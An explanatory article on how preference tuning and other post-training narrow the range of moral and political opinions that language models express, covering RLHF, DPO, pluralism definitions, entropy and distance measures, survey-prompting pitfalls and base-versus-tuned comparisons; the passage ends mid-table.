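# How preference tuning narrows the moral and political opinions that language models express

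## How a language model comes to express moral opinions

A large language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them moral and political questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong, whether a country should admit more refugees, or whether a doctor may help a dying patient end their life. The answers depend on how the model was trained. A developer first trains the model to predict ordinary text, then turns it into an assistant in several further stages, some of which use judgments about which of two answers is better. Since about 2023, researchers have asked whether the later stages shrink the range of moral and political views that a model expresses, and if so why. *Narrowing* means that a model's answers become concentrated on fewer views. Technical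 papers often call it mode collapse or diversity collapse.

### One prompt, many possible answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

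P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Two runs of the same prompt can produce different answers, even opposite ones, because the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. At 1 the software uses them unchanged, and lower values favour the tokens that were already likely. A single reply is one sample from a distribution, and researchers who write about a model's opinion mean the distribution. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, say they use the word "opinion" for brevity. They regard models as reflecting the opinions of the people involved in their design, not as holding opinions of their own.

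Suppose that people are asked "Should the law let doctors help terminally ill adults to die? Answer yes or no," and 60 percent answer yes and 40 percent no. Two models are then asked the same question many times. A *base model*, which is a language model trained only to predict text, answers yes 50 percent of the time. A *tuned model*, which is the same model after all its later training, answers yes about 98 percent of the time. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The people in the comparison are the *reference population*. The choice of population matters because the same model's answers can be close to one country's split and far from another's.

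The example also assumes a neutral prompt. A model's *default answer* is the one it gives when the prompt names no perspective. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) adds that the prompt should include no earlier conversation. Asking a model to reply as a Catholic bishop or a typical voter in Russia measures how far instructions can change its answer. Chat products often place a hidden message from the operator before the user's question, so the default answer that researchers measure may differ from the reply a customer sees.

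### From text prediction to assistant

The first stage of training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable across a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose passages that raise the assisted-dying question continue with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. If the model puts probability p on "yes", its average loss is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = ½. At p = 0.98 the loss would be nearly three times as high, because the model would give "no" a probability of only 0.02. Text prediction thus favours a model that reproduces the frequencies in its data. People who write about assisted dying online are not a random sample of the public, which is why the base model in the example is at 50/50 and the public is at 60/40.

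A base model makes a poor assistant. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Post-training* is everything developers do to change this after the model has learned to predict text.

After pretraining, the next step is usually supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers with the same loss as in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used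 about a million examples, most of them machine-written. Because the loss is the same, the model still learns to match the frequencies in its training data, which now consists of these example answers. If the data contain only one answer to a prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with probability one.

*Preference tuning* comes next. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it needs comparisons instead of demonstrations. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to a prompt and a judge picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

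P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Only the difference between the scores matters. If 60 of 100 judges prefer the answer that supports assisted dying, the best-fitting difference is log(60/40), or about 0.41.

The formula does not specify whose choices the model learns from. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to any broader notion of "human values". Written principles can also supply part of the signal. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied an Anthropic model that had learned helpfulness from comparisons made mainly by North Americans, and honesty and harmlessness from a short list of principles.

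The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Writing π for the model's distribution over answers and π₀ for the distribution at the start of this stage, usually that of the fine-tuned model, training seeks the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the new model gives, so it grows as the model moves away from its starting distribution. The larger the weight λ, the closer the model stays to that distribution and the less it can change to increase reward. (Many papers write β for this weight, but Dierking and colleagues use β for its inverse.) The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment and becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization*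 (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty is also meant to preserve variety and stop the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

Their own method, DPO, is a shortcut to the same goal. The objective above has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. Solving for the reward, however, gives r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x), and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss that the developer can apply to the language model directly, with y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one:

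−log σ( λ log[π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x)] − λ log[π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, so it takes much less compute.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the purpose of preference tuning with the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its replies. On factual questions, then, developers want a model's answers not to match how often people hold each belief. Assisted dying is a harder case because the same training applies, but there is no agreed answer to train toward.

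A newer stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. No program can check an answer about assisted dying, so any effect on moral answers is indirect. Training could still change those answers because it adjusts the same internal numbers that produce them, and Lambert reports that many developers drop the KL penalty, which limits how far training moves the model, in long runs of this kind.

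The order of the training stages varies. DeepSeek trained R1 on an initial set of examples, then on reasoning problems at large scale, then returned to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a mix of checkable and preference rewards. By 2026 several developers were training specialist copies of a model and merging their skills into a single model. Comparing a base model with a finished product therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages. Attributing a difference to preference tuning requires copies of the model from before and after that stage, which many companies do not release.

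### Three ways to read off an opinion

The quickest way to measure a model's opinion is to compare the probabilities it assigns to listed answers. A researcher gives the model a question with lettered answers and records the probability of each letter as the next token. If "A" (yes) and "B" (no) each receive 0.3 and other tokens share the rest, dividing each by their total of 0.6 gives 50% yes and 50% no. Santurkar and colleagues measured opinions this way and calculated the probability of refusal separately. The method suits base models because they follow instructions badly, which often makes their free continuations impossible to interpret, as *Look at the Text* (2024) points out.

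Tuned models' opinions are harder to read from the probabilities of answer letters. These models may open with a courtesy or a disclaimer instead of a letter, and the most probable letter may differ from the one in the written reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports this mismatch. Even when the letters match, they can mislead. Durmus and colleagues print a reply about sex between unmarried adults that selects "Depends on the situation" and then explains that an AI system makes no moral judgments. Counting letters would record this reply as a position, although a reader might see it as a refusal. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), however, first-token probabilities closely tracked repeated answers on fixed-option survey questions, but the paper warns against extending that result to open-ended text.

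In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the same question many times, sorts the replies and counts them, so the method doesn't depend on the first token. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) used it in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, partly because several companies hide token probabilities from outsiders. In one of their scenarios, which resembles the example above, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child for help with suicide, and the options are to assist or to refuse. They put every scenario in six forms, using three wordings and two orders of the options, and averaged the results so that no single phrasing would decide the outcome.

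Small samples often miss rare answers. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, calculate that an option with 10 percent probability has an 81 percent chance of never appearing in five draws at temperature 0.7. This is partly because of the low temperature, which with two options cuts the 10 percent to about 4. The invented tuned model has a 2 percent probability of answering "no", so ten draws at temperature 1 would include no "no" answers about 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰), and a researcher who stopped there would report unanimity. Shen and colleagues also changed the prompt style, the order of the options and their labels. These changes considerably shifted the option probabilities, the sampled answers and a third measure based on the probability of the full answer wording.

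The remaining method drops the answer options and judges the stance of free text, which is closest to how people use assistants. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models for a paragraph on each scenario and had another model grade it from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Even people grade such text imprecisely. The study's two human annotators gave the same grade to 56 percent of a test sample, though they came within one point of each other on 95 percent. The study also collected direct 1-to-5 ratings, and for some models the two formats gave noticeably different results.

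The stance a model expresses also depends on what the prompt asks for. *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of realistic requests for writing help, defines default stance bias as a consistent stance that the user did not request. This definition only works with neutral requests. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) objects that writing-assistance prompts mostly measure compliance, because many of them tell the model which side to take. Studies also need a rule for counting refusals. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which covers 107 propositions from the Swedish election campaign, includes them in the total as a separate category. Leaving them out would make a model that usually declines, but agrees when it does answer, look like a firm supporter.

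Some researchers instead ask the model to state percentages, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) does. These percentages don't measure how often the model itself gives each answer. A tuned model could write "60 percent yes, 40 percent no" when asked how the public would answer and still answer yes 98 times in 100 when asked the question directly.

### From opinion surveys to a hypothesis

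Earlier researchers had noticed that some models expressed views associated with the political left, but they had relied on small sets of questions. In March 2023, Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research surveys and compared nine models' answers with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. The nine included both base models and models tuned on human feedback, so the researchers could measure the effect of tuning. They called the dataset a probe and warned against using it as a target, since an exact match with American opinion might not be desirable.

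That June, Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries, using 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They examined one tuned model, so they could study whose answers it resembled but not how it differed from its base model. In July, Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models moral dilemmas instead of poll questions.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) made the claim about training explicit in *Position*, a roadmap for what they call pluralistic alignment. They distinguished three things a "pluralistic" model might do: cover all the reasonable answers in one response, adopt a stated perspective on request, or give each answer about as often as a reference population does. They called the last *distributional pluralism* and hypothesized that current alignment techniques can reduce it when the population is internet users. Text prediction,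 they argued, pushes a model to give each answer in proportion to its frequency among the people who wrote the training text, but the alignment procedures that follow do not. They cited the surveys of 2023 and added their own comparison, but wrote that a proper test would need large-scale experiments across many more domains.

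## Three meanings of pluralism and how each is measured

Whether training has removed variety from a model's answers depends on what counts as variety. Sorensen and colleagues named their three kinds of pluralism Overton, steerable and distributional. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, keeps all three terms.

### Covering the views, adopting one, matching the public

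*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, which in political science is the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, Sorensen and colleagues write W(x) for the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning its response contains every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one. A single reply about assisted dying might meet this standard by explaining the arguments for a law limited to the terminally ill, for a broader law and for keeping a ban, without choosing among them. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this form for advice, because seeing several judgments encourages people to deliberate.

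The weak point of Overton pluralism is that somebody has to decide which views fall inside the window. One proposal in the paper is to poll a population, group similar answers together and keep the groups whose support passes a threshold. A view held by 4 percent of people would be excluded at a threshold of 5 percent but included at 1 percent, possibly along with some fringe claims. Developers may also exclude answers on safety grounds. A poorly chosen window can produce false balance, where a reply gives a poorly supported position the same standing as a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would help, but Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models did this poorly.

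Wu and Bodhwani measure Overton pluralism with two ratios. Let O_H be the set of views that people support and O_M the set of views in the model's reply:

coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

Suppose people hold four positions on assisted dying, and a reply describes two of them plus one that nobody holds. Coverage is 2/4 and validity is 2/3. A model could reach full coverage by listing every imaginable position, so coverage means little without validity. Computing either ratio, or any coverage score such as OvertonScore, also requires someone to judge when two differently worded passages express the same view.

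*Steerable pluralism* is a model's ability to answer from a perspective it is asked to take. Let A be a set of perspectives, such as cultures, schools of political thought or particular values. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for every perspective a in A, its response to x given a is consistent with a or follows from it. Writing assistants and simulated debates need this ability. What belongs in A is disputed, since a developer may not want a model to adopt every perspective on request (the paper's example is hate speech). Broad labels can also lead to stereotypes. A model told to answer as a Catholic might oppose assisted dying every time, leaving out Catholics who disagree with their church. Wu and Bodhwani therefore separate movement, which means that the answer changes with the label, from fidelity, which means that the new answer reflects what the group thinks.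 Showing fidelity requires independent evidence of the group's views.

A model has *distributional pluralism* with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as members of that population are. Researchers need this property if they want to try out a survey on a model before paying human respondents. But it isn't obvious which population a general assistant should match. A model that matches a population will also repeat its harmful opinions as often as its members express them, unless the developer first removes answers outside some range considered reasonable. And for many open-ended questions, nobody has counted how often people give each answer.

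A model can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. A model that answers the assisted-dying question with only "yes" in 60 percent of runs and "no" in 40 percent, whatever perspective the user asks for, matches the public, but no reply covers both views and no instruction changes its answer. A model that responds to every prompt with a fair summary of the arguments on all sides, even when the user asks for a speech against legalization, has only Overton pluralism. The tuned model in the running example, which says yes 98 percent of the time by default, would have only steerable pluralism if it could still write a faithful speech for either side when asked. Dierking and colleagues similarly argue that a default that has collapsed onto one view does not imply a reduced ability to follow instructions, or vice versa.

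Some of these kinds of pluralism are hard to combine. A model that presents both sides in every reply can't also say yes in 60 percent of replies and no in 40 percent. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions and argue that each suits different uses.

### Entropy and distance

Distributional pluralism is the easiest of the three to put into numbers, and most of the evidence on narrowing uses two kinds of measure. Entropy describes how spread out one distribution is. For a distribution P over answers y,

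H(P) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ k when all k answers are equally likely. For a yes/no question, the maximum is 1 bit. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers often divide entropy by log₂ k, which puts every result between 0 and 1.

Entropy takes no account of which answer is which. People who split 60/40 in favour of assisted dying have the same entropy as a model that splits 60/40 against it. Comparing a model with people requires a distance between two distributions, and the simplest is total variation:

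TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

This is the share of probability that would have to move from one answer to another to turn P into Q. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares both distributions with their midpoint, R = ½(P + Q):

JS distance(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R) ) = √( H(R) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answers. For the tuned model, the midpoint between 60/40 and 98/2 is 79/21, which has an entropy of 0.741 bits. The two original distributions have entropies of 0.971 and 0.141 bits, which average 0.556. Subtracting this average from the midpoint's entropy gives 0.185, and the square root of that is a distance of 0.43.

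| | Yes / no | Entropy (bits) | Total variation from people | Jensen–Shannon distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 / 40 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model | 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Tuned model | 98 / 2 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

For scale, Sorensen and colleagues put the distance between American and Japanese answers at 0.26 on the cross-national questions that Durmus and colleagues collected. Published figures are not always comparable. Some papers report the Jensen–Shannon *divergence*, which is the square of the distance and is 0.19 for the tuned model. Others use natural logarithms, which would lower the tuned model's distance to 0.36. Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state which quantity they report and which logarithm they use.

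The distance can also be small when a model omits an opinion entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people divide 70/20/10 among three answers and a model divides 70/30/0. Total variation is only 0.10, the same as for the base model in the table, although the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. The Jensen–Shannon distance shows the omission more clearly, at 0.24 compared with 0.09 for the base model, but it too becomes small when the missing opinion is rare. If 1 percent of people say no and a model never does, the distance is 0.07. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately whether a model still gives the less common answers.

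Neither distance accounts for the order of answers on a scale. If everyone in a survey chooses "agree" on a four-point scale, a model that always chooses "strongly agree" and one that always chooses "strongly disagree" both have a total variation distance of 1 from the public. For such scales, Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale. That distance is one step for the first model and two for the second.

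### Why spread is not fidelity

Suppose that people split 90/10 on another question. A model that answers 50/50 has the highest possible entropy but is far from public opinion, with a total variation of 0.40 and a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.38. A model that answers 98/2 has lower entropy but is much closer, at 0.08 and 0.15. A fall in entropy after training therefore shows that answers have become more concentrated, but we have to compare them with people's answers to tell whether they have moved toward public opinion or away from it.

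Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. Americans split almost evenly between male and female, but nearly all answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The researchers averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the options. Base models of every size gave the options nearly equal probability on every question, so the spread in their answers had little to do with the content of the questions.

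Tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to the human populations, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions. The questions cover things a language model doesn't have, such as a sex or health insurance, so near-uniform answers are not strong evidence about moral opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the opinion surveys that Santurkar and Durmus had used. Again, each model appeared most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly divided.

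A model that splits its answers 50/50 is always closer to a group that splits 55/45 than to one that splits 90/10, whatever the subject. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models most resembled Americans who were lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. In those surveys, these groups had the most evenly split answers within the categories of income, ideology and religion. The models may therefore have resembled them because the groups' answers were evenly split, not because the models had learned anything about them.

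Entropy still falls after tuning, but this objection affects how to interpret the fall. If a base model answers 50/50 because its training text contained both views of assisted dying, tuning has removed real information about disagreement. If it answers 50/50 because it can't connect the letters A and B with the options, tuning may have removed only noise. Questions on which people strongly agree can help tell these cases apart, since a base model that had learned the distribution of opinion would give lopsided answers to them.

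### Whose disagreement counts

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of pluralism is incomplete unless it pairs an objective (Overton, steerable or distributional) with a human reference. They distinguish three kinds of reference. An *aggregate population* is any defined population that the study doesn't divide further, such as the adults of a single country. A *country or region* reference makes geography part of the comparison, as when a study compares a model's answers with those of people in Nigeria and Japan. A *subgroup* is a part of the population defined by social or demographic attributes, such as women over 65.

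Pairing each objective with each reference gives nine possible claims, and each needs its own evidence. To show that a model covers the views that older Americans consider defensible, researchers need interviews or polls about what that group finds reasonable. To show that it gives each answer as often as Americans do, they need response frequencies from a national survey. Only 29 of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani surveyed specified both an objective and a reference grounded in data about people. Some of these works made several claims, so Wu and Bodhwani counted 38 pairings: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. All four Overton pairings used an aggregate population, so none tested whether a reply covers what the members of a particular country or subgroup regard as reasonable. These counts describe only the works that met the survey's criteria, not the whole field.

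Aggregate results can conceal large errors about the groups inside them. The whole population's answers are a weighted average of the groups' answers:

P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g P_H(y | x, g)

Here P_H is the human distribution, g is a group and w_g is its share of the population. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent and 20 percent of people choose option A. A model that answers on behalf of each group gives 20 percent for the first and 80 percent for the second. Both the people and the model average 50 percent overall, so the total variation is zero for the population, but it is 0.6 for each group. A model can therefore match the population average exactly while reversing the views of both groups.

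Surveys measure smaller groups less precisely, so a smaller group is not automatically a better reference. A result of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, and about 14 points with 50. The base model's 10-point gap from the public would be clear in the full sample but indistinguishable from chance in the small one. Question wording, translation and the date of the survey add further uncertainty. Wu and Bodhwani want studies to report group sizes and show how uncertainty in the human figures affects the final distance.

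### How the order and wording of a question change the answer

The model's side of the comparison also contains errors, because many models favour an option for its letter or position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the options and measured "A-bias" as the share of choices that went to the letter A, minus the 1/k expected from a model with no preference among k options. Every model showed this bias, and it was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. It remains a problem in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, which treats reordering the options as the only workable remedy for commercial models that return text without probabilities.

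The size and direction of the effect differ between models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved the average answers of a model with only 3.5 billion parameters by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model tended to favour later options. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder effect in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose Jensen–Shannon distance from human answers ranged from 0.547 to 0.568 depending on the order of four options.

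Averaging over answer orders, as Dierking and colleagues do, corrects the bias but can make a model look balanced when it isn't. Suppose a model always picks option A, so it answers "yes" or "no" depending on which is listed first. Each prompt gives an entropy of zero, but the average is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Reporting the entropy for each order alongside the average would expose the problem.

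Changes in wording can produce the same illusion. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested models on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian axes. They replaced "What is your opinion on the following proposition" with close paraphrases and set the temperature to zero to remove randomness in sampling. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 propositions and Mistral 7B to 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

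Such reversals do not count as pluralism. If a model answered 98/2 to half of all wordings of a question and 2/98 to the other half, its pooled answers would be 50/50, but anyone who used one wording would nearly always get the same reply. For this reason, *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's instability under rewording, its position and the range of views it covers as separate properties.

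Format effects can be larger than the cultural differences a study is meant to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions for which they had human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the response scale and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. These changes often shifted a model's average answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study with one fixed format could therefore place a model near one country when a seemingly harmless change of format would have placed it near another. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who survey models register their methods in advance and try to overturn their own results.

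### Forced choices, refusals and free text

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem when a model does not select an option. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier papers that used the Political Compass Test on language models, and 10 of them instructed the model to pick one of the four options, none of which is neutral. Without that instruction, all ten models tested often failed to select an option, and three of the four GPT models never selected one. In a sample of 100 such replies, 95 percent stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides and only 6 percent declined to provide any answer. By the definitions above, many of those replies were closer to Overton pluralism than the forced answers were, but the test counted them as invalid.

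Adding a neutral option can remove an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to argue that GPT-4o valued human lives differently according to nationality. Khan and colleagues tested the model on pairs drawn from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o appeared to favour some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. The entropy of those answers is zero, the narrowest result possible, even though the model favoured no country. Low entropy can therefore mean that a model consistently expresses one opinion or consistently expresses none, and a study of moral narrowing has to report which.

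How researchers treat refusals can change the result just as much. Suppose a tuned model declines the assisted-dying question 80 times in 100, says yes 18 times and no twice. If researchers leave out the refusals, the split is 90/10, with an entropy of 0.47 bits and a total variation of 0.30 from the public. If they count refusal as a third answer, the entropy rises to 0.82 bits and the distance to 0.80, so the same replies look more varied and much less representative. Categories can also be too broad. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the "refused" group for free-text answers includes explicit refusals, neutral positions with no matching option in the survey, and replies that did not fit the question.

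Röttger and colleagues also asked for short free-text pieces, such as blog posts, and classified each as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. For about one proposition in three, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the other direction, which suggests that the format pushed the answers one way. The free-text prompts still told the model to take a clear stance, so the experiment did not remove the pressure to choose. Rewording the prompts still reversed answers on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral. Röttger and colleagues recommend using tests that resemble a specific use, trying many variations of the prompt, and limiting conclusions to the setting tested. Their models date from 2023, so the exact rates should not be applied to current ones.

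*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, partly supports restricting the answers a model can give. It tested eight ways of obtaining survey answers from ten openly available models, using 32 million simulated responses. Making the model choose from the valid options in a fixed output format predicted individual respondents best overall. For the largest models, this method was also nearly as consistent across option orders and labels as classifying free text, with agreement scores of 0.74 and 0.76 respectively, where 1 is perfect. First-token probabilities, the usual method in the early opinion studies, scored 0.27. But each prompt described a particular person and asked the model to predict that person's answer. The results therefore show how to simulate respondents, which is a different task from finding out what a model says by default.

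Even when the question and the model stay the same, the result depends on how the model's answer distribution is obtained. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models to represent the answers of demographic groups in three ways. GPT-4's average total variation from the real groups was 0.55 when measured from the probabilities of the answer letters, 0.28 when it wrote out a string of 30 sample answers, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. Guessing that every option was equally popular would have given 0.36, so GPT-4 did worse than a uniform guess with the first method and better with the other two.

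In the same study, Meister and colleagues also ran a test where the correct distribution was known. They told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities were far from that bias, but the sequences it wrote and the percentages it stated were much closer. Flattening GPT-4's token probabilities with a temperature adjustment reduced its survey distance from 0.55 to 0.27, which suggests that much of the error came from overconfidence rather than from misidentifying the popular answers.

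## Tuned models compared with their base models

A tuned model and its base model share the same architecture and pretraining text, so any difference in their answers to a moral question must come from post-training or from how researchers asked it. Companies do not release the base versions of their leading models, so the evidence comes from older commercial systems and from models whose weights anyone can download.

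### Survey answers before and after tuning

The 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues included four base models and five models tuned on human feedback, all from OpenAI or AI21 Labs. To compare them with the public, the researchers turned the Wasserstein distance W into a score they called representativeness:

representativeness = average over all questions of [1 − W(model, people) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of answer options, excluding refusals. W is measured in steps along the answer scale, so its largest possible value is N − 1. A score of 1 means the model's answers match people's exactly. With only two options, W equals the total variation, so on the assisted-dying question the invented base model would score 0.90 and the tuned model 0.62.

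No model came close to matching the public. Every one of the 60 demographic groups in the surveys was more similar to the American population as a whole than any of the nine models was. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the company had trained with RLHF, did worse than the base model davinci. The scores by group show where it lost ground:

| Survey respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
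|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The base model most resembled moderates and people on low incomes, while the tuned model most resembled liberals and people on high incomes. The tuned model was further than the base model from every ideological and income group, including liberals, but the distance grew least for liberals and people on high incomes.

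The main reason seems to be that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues checked this by mathematically exaggerating each group's majorities, turning a 60/40 split into something more like 98/2, and comparing the models with these exaggerated views on contentious topics. text-davinci-003's answers came close to the exaggerated views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99 percent. If the researchers had looked only at each group's most common answer, the model would have seemed to represent Democrats very well.

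The groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the contractors who had rated answers for InstructGPT. Many of those contractors were young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues do not claim that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published details of the data or workforce behind its commercial models.

AI21's tuned model scored almost the same as its base model, with 0.804 versus 0.810 for moderates and 0.788 versus 0.786 for liberals. Tuning on human feedback may have had less effect on this model, or the base model, j1-grande, may already have had some instruction tuning. Santurkar and colleagues, who classified the models by what the vendors had disclosed, warn of the second possibility.

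Sorensen and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-documented models, mainly Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. They used the 741 questions in Durmus and colleagues' collection of cross-national surveys that both Americans and Japanese had answered, along with a 120-item personality questionnaire. One survey question asks whether divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. For each question, they averaged the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer letters over five prompts, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between these averages and people's answers.

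On the opinion questions, every tuned model's answers were further from Americans' answers than its base model's were. The distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Japanese and American answers were 0.26 apart, which is closer than any base model came to the Americans.

The personality questionnaire produced one exception, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers were closer to people's than those of davinci-002 (0.44 against 0.60). Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about this pair because OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models and they could not confirm that davinci-002 was the base of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

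The "aligned" models had also gone through different training. Llama 2's chat versions had RLHF and Gemma's tuned version had both RLHF and supervised fine-tuning, but Alpaca and Tulu, the two tuned descendants of LLaMA, had only supervised fine-tuning. Tulu was at a distance of 0.52 from American answers and Alpaca at 0.41, compared with 0.38 for LLaMA itself. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore shift a model's answers substantially without any preference tuning, and the size of the shift probably depends on the example answers used in training.

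These models are small by current standards, and all date from 2024 or earlier. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) ran a similar test on Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, using seven datasets, mainly human survey and judgment data. On every task, the instruction-tuned versions were further from the target distributions than the pretrained versions.

### How much of the gap is spread

Some of the base models' advantage may come only from spreading their answers evenly, since evenly spread answers are never very far from those of a divided public. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among the answers to each question, which preserves the entropy but removes any link between the probabilities and particular answers. They then measured the distance from people's answers again.

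| Base model → tuned model | Distance from US answers | Distance after shuffling | Entropy (US public: 0.99) |
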